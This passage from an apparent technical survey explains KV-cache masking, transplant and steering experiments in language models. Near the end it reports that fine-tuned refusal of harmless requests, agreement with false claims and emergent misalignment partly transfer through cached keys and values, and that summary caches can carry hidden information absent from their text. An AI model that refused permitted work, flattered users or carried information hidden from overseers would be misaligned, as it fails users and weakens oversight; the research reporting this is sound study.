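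Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how large this leak can be. They were studying how to update a model's memory when a fact changes, and wrote 600 histories of linked facts, each followed by an update. One history says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. To answer who employed the original creator, the model needs the old record linking Abe Sapien to Mignola.

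They removed access to the old records in four ways. They either hid a record only while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, or recomputed all the later tokens with the record hidden from them too. In each case, they either left the later tokens at their original positions or moved them up to close the gap. Deleting the text and rerunning the prompt both recomputes the later tokens and closes the gap. The table gives the percentage of questions about the past that each model answered correctly.

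| Access to the old records | Later positions | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | unchanged | 88.2 | 85.8 | 97.0 |
| Hidden from question and answer | unchanged | 74.0 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Hidden from question and answer | moved up | 74.0 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| Hidden from all later tokens | unchanged | 32.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |
| Text deleted and prompt rerun | moved up | 33.5 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

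Moving the later tokens made almost no difference. The masked records were short, whereas Liu's large losses came from a gap of 32,000 tokens. Recomputing the later tokens had a large effect in all three models. For Qwen3-32B, the late mask lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while hiding the records from all later tokens lowered it by 52. The late mask alone therefore produced little more than a quarter of the full effect, and about the same fraction or slightly less in the two smaller models.

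Even the full cut left a fair number of correct answers. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old employer's name still appeared elsewhere in the text, so a model could sometimes pick it without the link. The leak also affected questions about the present, but there it lowered accuracy. Recomputing the later tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on current facts from 84.2% to 95.7%, presumably because traces of the old record had been interfering.

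Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, examined what the later tokens hold, using prompts that gave a rule and a fact. For example, a prompt might say that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", then give the order's status. After the model had processed the whole prompt, Li replaced the keys and values of the status with those for a different status and left the rest of the cache alone. If the model decided by reading the status itself, the decision should have changed, but in Llama-3.1-8B it didn't. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the decision from a fresh run with the new status, the result was −0.028. Recomputing everything after the status gave 1.0.

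Li then kept the status fixed and changed one word of the rule so that the correct action reversed. Copying the later tokens' cache entries from this prompt into the original transferred the reversed decision almost perfectly, with scores of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Copying only the changed word's entry had no effect. Li concludes that the later tokens store the conclusion and not the status. The experiment rules out a plain copy of the status, but it may not rule out a copy of the changed rule word, which the model could combine with the status later. The timing favours Li's reading, since a probe could decode the conclusion from a later token about a third of the way up the network, well before the answer was settled at the decision position at about three quarters, although this doesn't show that the model used the conclusion stored there.

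The information was quite concentrated in the Qwen3 and Llama models. Copying the eight most influential later positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones. Li reports that the influential positions were disproportionately punctuation, line breaks and similar separators. The results were less clear-cut in the replication on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the chosen eight. Replacing only the status recovered 0.137 in Mistral-7B, which is small but well above Li's general result of under 0.01.

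The result also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. When Li let Qwen3-8B reason first, replacing only the status changed the decision completely, because the model went back and read the status while reasoning. A late mask on the same span could therefore have almost no effect on an immediate answer but a large effect on one that follows written reasoning.

Information can also survive after its original cache entry is deleted. DeLise and Cromelin ran five models with a cache that kept only the latest 512 positions. The prompt introduced a short code, continued with filler text about subjects such as trees and weather, and ended by asking for the code. The models chose among four candidates, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

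While the code's own entry was still available to the last token, all five models scored 100%. Everything before the code had left the cache by then, including the first token, so losing the attention sink had not yet done visible harm. In a second version of the task with a longer introduction to the code, they measured what happened as the code moved further out of reach:

| Model | Last token cannot read the code | Last nine tokens cannot read the code |
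|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

The first column is a weak test of memory, because most of the question's tokens could still attend to the code and pass it to the last token. Nine tokens is about the length of the whole question, so to score well in the second column a model had to rely mainly on information about the code that the filler tokens before the question had stored. Mistral-7B and Muse Glimmer could do this, but the small Qwen models could not. The two that succeeded both have layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, and DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with such layers may teach a model to pass information along. Their suggestion is a guess based on five models that also differ in size and training data.

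The size of the leak therefore depends on the model. The same late mask might remove most of an instruction's effect in a small Qwen model and hardly any of it in Muse Glimmer, even if both models depended equally on the instruction.

Shi and colleagues found what may be the same leak in OpenVLA, a robot-control model whose input places the camera image before the written instruction. Hiding the image from the action tokens during generation lowered success on a set of spatial tasks from 75.5% to 44.0%, so the robot still often succeeded without that direct access. Blocking attention between image and text during prefill lowered success to zero, even though the action tokens could read the image directly. The text positions had probably picked up visual information that the actions needed. But a mask during prefill can also do damage of its own, as it may have done in π0.5.

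A mask that starts with the prefill and covers every later position avoids the leak, for the reasons given in the cut argument. The late mask is still useful for testing whether the model attends to the original words while it answers. A large gap between the results of the two masks is evidence that later tokens already carry the information.

### Checking that the mask took effect

The most direct check is to look at the attention weights after the softmax. They should be zero for every blocked pair, at every masked layer and for every generated token, and the remaining weights should sum to one. Fast attention implementations often do not return these weights, so the check may require running a few prompts through a slower one.

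The mask also has to cover the right tokens. Tokenizers sometimes join a word to the punctuation or space beside it, and a mask that is off by one token leaves part of the span visible. Zhou and colleagues wanted to hide the number but not the unit in phrases like "12 hours". They used the tokenizer's record of where each token begins and ends in the text to confirm that the unit stayed outside the mask.

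The unit mattered because the later record in this experiment read, in effect, "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". When Zhou and colleagues masked the whole earlier record, the preference for the new quantity over the old one rose in all eight models, by 7 to 23 nats relative to a control. Six of the models gave fewer complete answers than before, although a graded score would have counted the result as a success. Some left out the unit or got it wrong. Two Gemma models reached the length limit on 117 of 120 answers, usually after giving the correct quantity. When the mask covered only the number, every model answered all 60 questions correctly.

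As a control, the experiment masked the same number of tokens in a neutral note, and the models still gave 59 or 60 complete answers out of 60. The failures therefore came from hiding those particular tokens, not from hiding that many. However, the control didn't match how much attention the tokens received. If the neutral note received little attention, hiding it would barely have changed the other attention weights.

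Shi and colleagues applied the same kind of mask to the instruction, which they expected to matter little. Averaged over four sets of tasks, hiding the images from π0.5's action tokens lowered performance by 95.9 percentage points, while hiding the instruction's tokens lowered it by 1.3. The small drop from hiding the instruction makes it unlikely that masking itself breaks the model.

Hybrid models need one more check because masking attention does not block their recurrent layers. Zhou and colleagues masked only the attention layers of one hybrid, Qwen3.8-27B, and it still gave all 60 complete answers with the whole earlier record hidden. Its recurrent layers may have kept the unit. But the only other model to give all 60 was Llama-3.1-70B, which has no recurrent layers. Each kind of quantity in the test came with only one unit, so both models could also have guessed it.

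## Transplanting keys and values between prompts

Masking can show that an answer depended on a span, but not what information the model took from it. A transplant can be more specific because the replacement keys and values come from a prompt whose contents we know.

### Running a transplant

The method needs two prompts, a donor and a recipient. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) used short programs. A recipient might set a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, run the operation a = b + 1, and ask for a, so the correct answer is 19. The donor is the same except that b = 22, so its answer is 23. The operation line has the same text in both prompts, but the model processes it after the assignments, so the line's keys and values can depend on them.

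The researcher runs the model on each prompt up to the end of the operation line and keeps both caches. The researcher then copies the donor's keys and values for the chosen tokens, at the chosen layers, over the recipient's. The model processes the question with this mixed cache and answers. An answer of 23 matches the donor, and 19 matches the recipient. Any other answer often means that the transplant disrupted the computation.

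The recipient has to continue from just after the transplanted tokens. Otherwise, later cache entries may already hold information from the original operation line, which is the same leak that affects late masks.

Wu and Shomali score a transplant by the share of answers that follow the donor minus the share that follow the recipient. The score can be zero because answers split evenly between the two or because no answer follows either, so it is safer to report both shares as well.

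What a transplant can detect depends on how the donor prompt differs from the recipient. In one experiment, both prompts contained the same operation, swapping a and b, but the donor had different values. After the transplant, Llama-3.1-8B gave the donor's result in only 1.3% of answers and correctly swapped the recipient's own values in 82%. The model could still have used the transplanted entries, because entries that held only the operation would have produced the same result.

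Wu and Shomali therefore also tried donors with a different operation. The donor kept all four of the recipient's values but ran a = c + 1. After this transplant the model answered 21 on 64% of items, compared with 0.8% without it. When they also masked the line c = 20, the rate fell to zero. The transplanted entries determined which line the model read the number from.

### Keeping the positions aligned

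A cached key also depends on where its token stood in the prompt. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which treats each key and query as a list of number pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, the dot product of a query at position $i$ with a key at position $j$ is

$$(R_i q) \cdot (R_j k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k)$$

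so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where the pair sits in the text. Software usually stores keys after rotating them. If a span starts at position 12 in the donor and position 15 in the recipient, a copied key still behaves like a key at position 12, three positions too far from every later token. Multiplying it by $R_3$ corrects this. Values have no rotation, so they need no correction. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the embeddings instead, position and content mix from the first layer onwards, and no single rotation can separate them.

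Writing prompts whose tokens line up is simpler. Wu and Shomali used values that each took up one token in the Llama models, and their code checked before every transplant that the spans had the same positions. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, trimmed the longer of their two prompts until both had the same number of tokens.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, studied models that do some reasoning steps as hidden vectors instead of written words. In one small test, the donor and recipient could stop after different numbers of steps, so the researchers aligned the steps by counting back from the last one. Copying the aligned cache entries, along with the current hidden vector, transferred the donor's answer in 26 of the 27 pairs that stopped at different steps.

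### Inserting state and overwriting it

The direction of a transplant determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. Suppose one prompt begins "Reply in French." and another begins "Reply in brief." Copying the full stop's keys and values from the French run into the other run tests whether they are sufficient for a French reply. Copying the other run's keys and values for the full stop into the French run tests whether the originals are necessary, because it replaces them with ones that contain no request for French.

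Wu and Shomali ran both tests on unmodified models, using prompts with six assignment lines. They wanted to know how the operation line identifies the variable it reads, called the operand. Making only the name match the donor's operand caused 41% of answers to follow the donor. Matching only its line position gave 32% and matching only its value gave 13%, while a comment at the end of the line had no effect. In a harder version of the test, these clues pointed to different recipient lines and competed. The table gives the effect of transplanting parts of the operation line in this version, in percentage points:

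| Entries transplanted | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole operation line, all layers | +46 | +31 |
| Whole line, layers 12–15 only | +43 | +6 |
| Whole line, layers 14–17 only | not run | +24 |
| Whole line, layers 16–23 only | 0 | +13 |
| Operand's name only | +34 | +24 |
| All other tokens in the line | +1 | +2 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, four of the 32 layers produced almost the whole effect, and most of it came from a single token, the b in a = b + 1.

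For the necessity test, they overwrote that token's keys and values in three ways. The "fresh" version came from an identical prompt whose operation read a variable with no assigned value. The "mean" version was an average over prompts, and the third was all zeros. This table gives the change in correct answers:

| Model and layers | Fresh | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 12–15 | −75 | −54 | −76 |
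| Mistral-7B, layers 12–15 | −15 | −13 | −19 |
| Mistral-7B, layers 16–19 | −37 | −26 | −33 |
| Mistral-7B, all 32 layers | −53 | −46 | −61 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 99% before the overwriting. Overwriting the same token below layer 12 or above layer 15 lowered accuracy by at most two points, so the sufficiency and necessity tests identify the same layers. Overwriting with the mean lowered accuracy less than the other two replacements did, perhaps because an average keeps whatever the prompts have in common.

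The wrong answers also help show what the token did. With the fresh version at layers 12–15, Llama added one to the old value of the variable being written in 51% of cases, as though the line read a = a + 1. The model could still do the addition but no longer had the information about which variable to read.

In Mistral-7B, the result depended heavily on how the layers were grouped. Wu and Shomali first tested fixed groups such as layers 12–15 and 16–19, and neither had an effect close to that of all layers together. The important layers were 14–17, which those two groups had split between them.

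Mistral's information was also less concentrated in one token. Overwriting the tokens after the operand with the fresh version at every layer lowered performance by 21 points, which Wu and Shomali attribute to a backup copy of the record. They report the same for CodeLlama-13B. Yet transplanting everything except the operand's name barely changed which line Mistral read. The backup copy apparently could help the model find the recipient's own operand, but could not redirect the model while the operand's original entries remained. A sufficiency test that covered only those later tokens would have missed the copy.

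### What a trained reader can find in the same entries

An unmodified model might leave some of the information in its cache unused. To test for this, Wu and Shomali froze the model's weights and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter was off while the model processed the prompt and on while it processed the question and answer, so training could change how the model read the cache but not what the cache contained. During training, a mask hid every line of the problem except the operation.

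One task puts items in boxes. A prompt might place the needle in Box F, then include an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes F and B. The swap line names no items. With only that line visible, the unmodified models named the right item at most 6% of the time, while trained readers did so 75% to 100% of the time. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, with nothing masked, reached at most 25%. The models had therefore stored information about the items at the swap line but rarely used it to answer.

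They then repeated the b = 22 transplant with all four assignments masked. The trained readers answered 23 on 47% to 51% of items, an answer they could only get from the copied entries. With the recipient's own entries, or entries from a donor in which every value was different, they answered 23 at most 5% of the time. The unmodified Llama answered 23 on 12% of items. The readers got the value from the operand's name, again mainly in layers 12–15. The token the original model uses to find the right line therefore also holds that line's value.

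The trained reader is in effect an elaborate probe, and the original model used the entries mostly as an address. Wu and Shomali acknowledge that the reader may be computing something new from the entries instead of looking up a stored value. Readers trained on values from 10 to 25 were only 3% to 17% accurate when the answer was between 30 and 45, though they still worked when only the other values in the prompt were outside the trained range.

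In a related test on the line a = b + 1, readers could recover the donor's values for a and b, which the line mentions, but not for a variable it doesn't mention. This suggests that the operation line records only what the operation reads and writes. The result needs some caution because Wu and Shomali chose this comparison after the measure they had planned to use showed no effect, though a second trained reader gave a similar result.

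### Choosing the neutral state

Zeros and a more natural replacement did about the same damage to Llama when applied to one token in the middle of a prompt, but the damage can differ greatly when they are applied to the whole prompt. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues replaced every prompt entry from a chosen layer upwards, either with zeros or with entries from a filler prompt. The filler prompt kept the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, but replaced the user's message with the letter "a" repeated to the same length.

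Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, normally solved 90% of a sample of 100 school maths problems. When the prompt's entries in the top six layers were replaced before the model began to write, it solved 88% with filler and 48% with zeros. With zeros in the top nine layers, it solved 1%. A researcher who used only zeros would conclude that the prompt's entries in the top six layers contributed 42 points, but with filler the loss is 2 points, which is within the noise for 100 problems.

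Zeros left the model unable to write coherent text, while filler made it lose some details of the problem. In one problem, the model had to find the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. With zeros in the top nine layers, it started a sentence and then kept repeating "dog". With filler, it reasoned coherently but used a 10% discount and answered $90. In another problem, filler led it to change the characters' names. Zeros also remove the attention sink at the first token, which may partly explain the incoherent output.

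Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that in the upper layers the model needs only the prompt's form, not its content. This holds only while the lower layers keep the original prompt, because new tokens can still attend to the problem there and carry it upwards in their own residual streams. The errors in the discount and the names suggest that layers 27–29 still supplied some content.

They also varied how much the model wrote before the replacement. With the top nine layers replaced, Qwen3-4B recovered to 87% if it had first written 25 tokens in the filler condition, but it needed about 170 in the zero condition. The model's own text stayed in the cache throughout, and after 25 tokens the model may already have restated the numbers it needed, so recovery after a delay doesn't show that it no longer needed the prompt's information. Filler did better than zeros in all four models they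 tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and on two sets of programming problems.

A donor prompt with its own task adds new information as well as removing the old, so it isn't neutral either. In one programming example, the model had to sort points by their distance from the origin using merge sort. After it had written 15 tokens, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues replaced the prompt's key and value entries from layer 12 upwards with those from a donor prompt. With a donor that sorted colours by brightness, the model still wrote a merge sort but compared brightness. With a donor that used bubble sort on email addresses, it switched to bubble sort and compared email domains. With a donor about prime numbers, it wrote code to find primes.

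In all three cases the function kept its original name, probably because the model had already written it. Across the programming benchmark, models recovered most easily with filler and least easily with donors from a different family of problems. Testing necessity with such donors would exaggerate how much the model depended on the removed entries.

### Controls for a transplant

The simplest control is to copy a run's own entries back into it. When Wu and Shomali did this, no accuracy figure changed, so the changes they saw with other donors came from replacing the entries with different ones.

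An irrelevant donor differs from the recipient in something that the question doesn't ask about. Using one shows how much of an effect comes from replacing the entries at all, whatever the replacements contain. In the box task, a relevant donor moved Llama-3.2-1B's scores towards the donor's item by an average of 1.5 nats more than an irrelevant donor did. The difference was positive for all 32 sets of prompts, but the model's answer changed to the donor's in only one of them.

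A donor with the same answer as the matching donor helps show whether the entries hold a finished answer or the information that produces it. In one problem of the kind Ding and colleagues used, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. A matching donor leaves her with 11 red balls and the same 8 blue ones, for an answer of 19. A same-answer donor also gives 19 but with different numbers of red and blue balls. If the transplanted entries stored only "19", both donors should work equally well.

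They tested this on a GPT-2-sized model trained with a method called CODI to reason in six hidden steps. They copied the values stored during those steps in the top third of the layers, along with the current hidden vector. The answer 19 scored highest among a few candidates in 99% of cases with the matching donor, but in 40% with the same-answer donor, not far above the 20% to 25% expected by chance. The stored values evidently held more than a reusable answer.

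A transplant of the full cache is the other extreme. By the argument about full cuts, it should carry over the donor's answer, except for anything the recipient's current token or hidden vector supplies. If it doesn't, the code or the alignment is probably wrong. If the full transplant works where smaller ones fail, the information may be spread across several parts of the cache.

Ding and colleagues found this pattern in three newly trained CODI-style models. Copying the full cache transferred the answer in 87% to 91% of cases. Copying only the reasoning steps did so in 21% to 43%, and copying only the prompt in 14% to 43%. Neither part reached their 80% threshold in any model, so they did not assign the answer to a single location. Without the full-cache control, the low figures could have been attributed to a faulty transplant.

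### Latent reasoning steps and the prompt's cache

Evidence from the original CODI model supports the natural expectation that the hidden reasoning steps carry the answer. When Ding and colleagues replaced the values from those steps in the model's top four layers with values from a random arithmetic problem, the original answer kept the highest score in only 21% of cases. Replacing the keys in the same places never changed which answer scored highest, so keys from another problem worked just as well. Three new models trained in a similar way didn't reproduce this localisation, so it is a property of one trained model rather than of the training method.

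In several larger models, the prompt's cached keys and values carried the answer. Ding and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to do arithmetic, look up entries in a list and follow chains of relations. Copying only the prompt's keys and values transferred the donor's answer in nearly every case, while copying only those from the reasoning steps never did. To test necessity, they replaced entries with ones from a random problem. The recipient's answer never kept the highest score when they replaced the prompt's entries, but it did at least 99% of the time when they replaced those from the reasoning steps.

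Part of this is unsurprising, because the prompt's entries contain the whole problem. In many of these tasks, transplanting a random donor's prompt entries produced that donor's answer just as reliably. The informative result is that the entries from the model's completed reasoning steps on the original problem remained in the cache but had no visible influence on the answer once the prompt entries changed.

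Two further tests support this. On four tasks, the 8-billion-parameter models already gave the correct answer the highest score before the reasoning steps had finished. After all six steps, setting the entries from those steps to zero never changed the highest-scoring answer. Setting the prompt's entries to zero reduced the share of highest-scoring answers that were correct to between 13% and 46%, although zeros across a whole prompt can break a model for other reasons. Ding and colleagues leave open whether the model had worked out the answer by the end of the prompt or went back to the facts in the prompt when it answered, and these tests do not settle the question.

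The location depended on the task as well as the model. In models with 1 billion parameters, the reasoning steps carried the answer to arithmetic problems, but the prompt carried it when the task was looking up an entry. The larger models often needed extra training before they could do the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Transplanting filler tokens

When a recipient prompt keeps its original question, the donor's information competes with it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed rows of dots between questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and their answers. In DeepSeek V3, an open-weights model with 671 billion parameters, 100 or more dots raised accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. Brauer and colleagues wanted to know whether the model uses the dots to hold intermediate results.

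They built 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values for the 100 dots from one question (the donor) to the other (the recipient). The dots are the same in both prompts, so any effect must come from what the model stored there while processing the different questions. The donor's answer ranked 96th among the recipient's possible next tokens before the transplant and 11th after it. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had originally answered the donor's question correctly and the recipient's incorrectly.

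The jump in rank shows that the dots held information specific to the question, but ranks can exaggerate the size of an effect, because a token can climb dozens of places while its probability stays small. The low rate of complete switches is unsurprising, because the model could still attend directly to the original question. Brauer and colleagues report that adding dots reduced the answer position's attention to the question at layer 40 from about 16% to 3–4%, which weakened this direct path but did not remove it.

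On a second task, the model had to solve a chain of equations using numbers given in the prompt. Across 409 pairs, the transplant moved the donor's answer from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but to the donor's answer in only 6% of all cases. Most changed answers matched neither prompt, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it cleanly replaced one intermediate value with another.

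Brauer and colleagues also tested whether particular dots held particular facts, using questions that add the atomic numbers of two elements. They decoded the model's vectors at each of 53 filler positions and found 12 where the first number was often readable. They then copied positions between questions that differed only in the first element. Copying all 53 raised the donor's answer by 70 places, and copying just those 12 raised it by 65. Copying the other 41 raised it by only 12 places and never produced a complete switch. For the second number, copying 16 positions raised the donor's answer by 49 places, compared with 58 for all 53. Here the positions where the number was decodable were also the ones that most affected the answer, which was not true of the quotient in Darade and Thorat's networks.

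These results seem to conflict with those of Baherwani and colleagues, who stopped filler tokens from attending to the question in Qwen3-235B and found that nearly all of the accuracy gain remained. The models and tasks differ, which may be the whole explanation. But the masks tested whether the accuracy gain needed information from the question to pass through the filler, while the transplants tested whether information in the filler could influence the answer. A model could store a usable intermediate result in the filler and still be able to reach the same answer without it, directly from the question.

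## Changing the cache while the words stay the same

Brauer and colleagues transplanted dots that were the same in both prompts, but the questions before them differed. A stricter comparison keeps every token the same and changes only the stored computation. It can test whether the cache holds anything the model could not recover by processing the text again.

Qasim and colleagues showed that an unmodified transformer that still has all its text can recompute its cache, so the cache holds nothing beyond what is in the text. The cache can hold more only if something besides the visible text went into making it. A researcher may have altered the model's activations while it processed the text, a model with different weights may have processed the text, or the model may have read a passage that is no longer visible.

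The rebuilt-cache control measures this extra part. The researcher keeps the original cache, then runs the same tokens through the model under ordinary conditions to make a second one. The model answers the same question from each cache. Any effect that remains with the rebuilt cache comes from the words, and any difference between the answers comes from state that only the original cache held. If the first run was also under ordinary conditions, the difference should be zero, which provides a check on the code.

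### Steering a model while it fills the cache

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* applies this control to steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Valence is how good or bad a state is. To make a valence vector, the researchers collected short first-person passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as dread and frustration. They averaged a model's middle-layer activations over each group and subtracted the bad average from the good one. They also removed the main directions along which neutral passages differed.

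In each session, the model read that it was in one of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" or "Zone M2", and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. It did this six times for each zone. The researchers steered it during the turns about one zone and left it alone during the others. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. They scored the answer by its choice margin:

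$$m = \log P(\text{steered zone}) - \log P(\text{other zone})$$

The dose ran from −1 to 1, and negative doses steered towards bad states. A full dose was roughly the strongest steering at which the model still wrote coherently. At full dose in OLMo-2-32B, the study's main model, the added vector was 30% as long as a typical residual vector.

Steering changed what OLMo wrote. At the full negative dose, it described a zone with crushing silence and flickering lights, and a model could reject that zone just by reading the description. The researchers therefore split the effect in two:

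$$\text{text channel} = m(\text{rebuilt cache}), \qquad \text{hidden-state channel} = m(\text{original cache}) - m(\text{rebuilt cache})$$

Both rose with the dose over 300 sessions.

In the first experiment, gloomy words always came with a gloomy cache, so the hidden-state channel might only have amplified what was already in the text. In a second experiment, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, steering the model only at the turns about one zone, so the words were the same at every dose. Over 160 sessions, the choice margin rose steadily with the dose, by about as much as the hidden-state channel had raised it in the first experiment. In one session, the margin was 1.78 nats with the ordinary cache and 3.53 with the fully steered one. The odds of choosing the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about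 34 to 1, although the model would have named that zone either way.

When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect of steering reversed in every model where it had one. This suggests that steering doesn't simply make a zone's name more likely to come up, whatever the question. Random vectors of the same length had effects near zero in OLMo. In the five models with a clear valence effect, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects than valence vectors.

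The researchers also checked whether steering had changed what the models remembered about the zones. Most models could repeat an earlier passage word for word about as well at high doses as at low ones, though Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B got worse. Steering still pushed the choice in the expected direction in all seven models when the passages were removed, leaving only the zone names and empty replies, although Gemma also responded strongly to random vectors.

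The effect grew with the strength of the steering and with the number of steered turns. One turn at full strength generally did more than six turns at one-sixth strength, although the total amount of steering was the same. The researchers tested weaker steering in three models and could still detect an effect at one thirty-second of full strength.

With fixed text, the result held in four of the six other models: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. On a score combining the "continue" and "avoid" questions, valence had a larger effect than any of 24 random vectors in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma it shrank at the largest doses.

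The models also differed in which part of the cache mattered. The researchers combined the keys from a steered cache with the values from an unsteered one, then did the reverse. Keys produced most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values produced most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo.

These experiments test sufficiency. They do not show that an unsteered model builds up this kind of hidden state. Without steering, a rebuilt cache would match the original.

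### What the choices say about felt states

The researchers chose this design because a model's statements about its feelings may only repeat what it was trained to say. Animal researchers often identify good and bad states by what an animal works to get or escape, and the researchers applied the same reasoning to models. They found that the link between valence and choice was weak in the base version of OLMo, before any training as an assistant. Most of the link appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector hardly changed between stages.

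In another experiment, OLMo had one tool for applying steering and another for clearing it. It cleared steering on about 35% of turns at the full negative dose, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4–5% for positive doses. It rarely applied positive steering to itself. This experiment did not hold the words fixed, so OLMo may have been responding to its own text.

The researchers write that none of this establishes that the models experience anything. One of their results also makes it less clear that the state belongs to the model in any sense. They rewrote the sessions so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the passages about her visits. The model's choice moved about as much as when the model itself had visited, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. Steering also shifted the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either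 zone. The cache seems to have recorded that a zone was good or bad, largely regardless of who had visited it.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes felt valence from functional valence, a state with the same causes and effects as pleasure or displeasure, whether or not anyone feels it. Williams argues that three other studies of emotion and wellbeing in language models do not establish even functional valence, because their tests cannot distinguish it from a preference, a value judgement, a belief about someone else's feelings, or role-play.

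The hidden-valence experiments have the same problem. Because the words are held constant, the model's behavior can't come only from reading gloomy text it wrote earlier. But a model whose cache marks a zone as unpleasant would avoid that zone even if it had never been in anything like an unpleasant state, and the results for Maya and Sam fit that explanation well.

### Summaries that keep traces of deleted text

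Extra state can also arise without steering, when a model reads text whose cache entries are later deleted. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then deletes the block's cache entries to save memory, and the model continues from the summary. But the model computed the summary's keys and values while it could still attend to the block, so they may hold information that the summary's words don't, just as information can leak past a mask applied late.

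To test this, the researchers ran their version of Qwen3-8B in two ways on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In the normal run, the model kept the original cache entries for each summary. In the other, it wrote each summary as usual, but the researchers then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. Accuracy was 66.1% with the original entries and 50.8% with the recomputed ones. The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the second from only 8, but 8 attempts still give 240 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

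It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from lost information. The model was trained only on summary entries computed with the block in view, so the recomputed entries were unfamiliar as well as less informative. A model trained on recomputed summaries might have shown a smaller gap. The words also match only up to the first recomputation, since the model then continues from a different cache and its later blocks and summaries can differ.

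A second experiment shows that a summary's cache entries can hold information that its text leaves out. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning trace whose summaries were unrelated to the passcode. They trained a probe to read the digits from the summaries' keys and values. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. The probe got 60–70% right from the second summary, which could attend to the passcode. From the third, which could not, it still got 26.7% in Qwen3-8B and 23.0% in Qwen3-32B. It did no better than guessing from the first summary, which came before the passcode.

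The digits must have reached the third summary through the entries of the second. The signal was much stronger in the last layer than in an early one (26.5% compared with 10.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model). A passcode doesn't help solve a maths problem, though, so the model may never use this information.

### Exchanging caches between a model and its fine-tuned version

Two models with different weights also compute different caches from the same prompt. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used this to ask whether a fine-tuned behaviour comes from changes in how the model processes the prompt, how it writes the answer, or both. They fine-tuned versions of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 tasks, mostly using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. They then gave each fine-tuned model's cache to its base model,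 and the base model's cache to the fine-tuned one.

| What fine-tuning taught | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step | mostly shows the behaviour | mostly loses it |
| Harmful attitudes learned from bad advice, agreeing with false claims | often shows it | mostly loses it |
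| Extracting data, parsing sentences, transcribing pronunciation | mostly does not show it | mostly keeps it |

The second row includes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, becomes harmful more generally. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache entries for the prompt and for each answer token after it was chosen, the rate was 4.8%.

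Exceptions included Llama-3.1-8B, which kept reasoning step by step with the base cache, and Qwen2.5, whose lower-case habit moved only partway in either direction. Fine-tuned models did get worse at parsing when the base model supplied the entries for the whole answer as well as the prompt, but 17–41% of those outputs were stuck in repetitive loops, so some of the loss was general breakdown.

The base model's own weights produce every word in these tests, even when it uses the other cache. If it answers in German, it must already have been able to write German, and the cache only had to trigger that ability. This may be why skills did not transfer, since a prompt's cache can trigger an existing ability more easily than it can add a new one. Caches can do more than this, though. Loos and Eberle cite work in which keys and values trained for the purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

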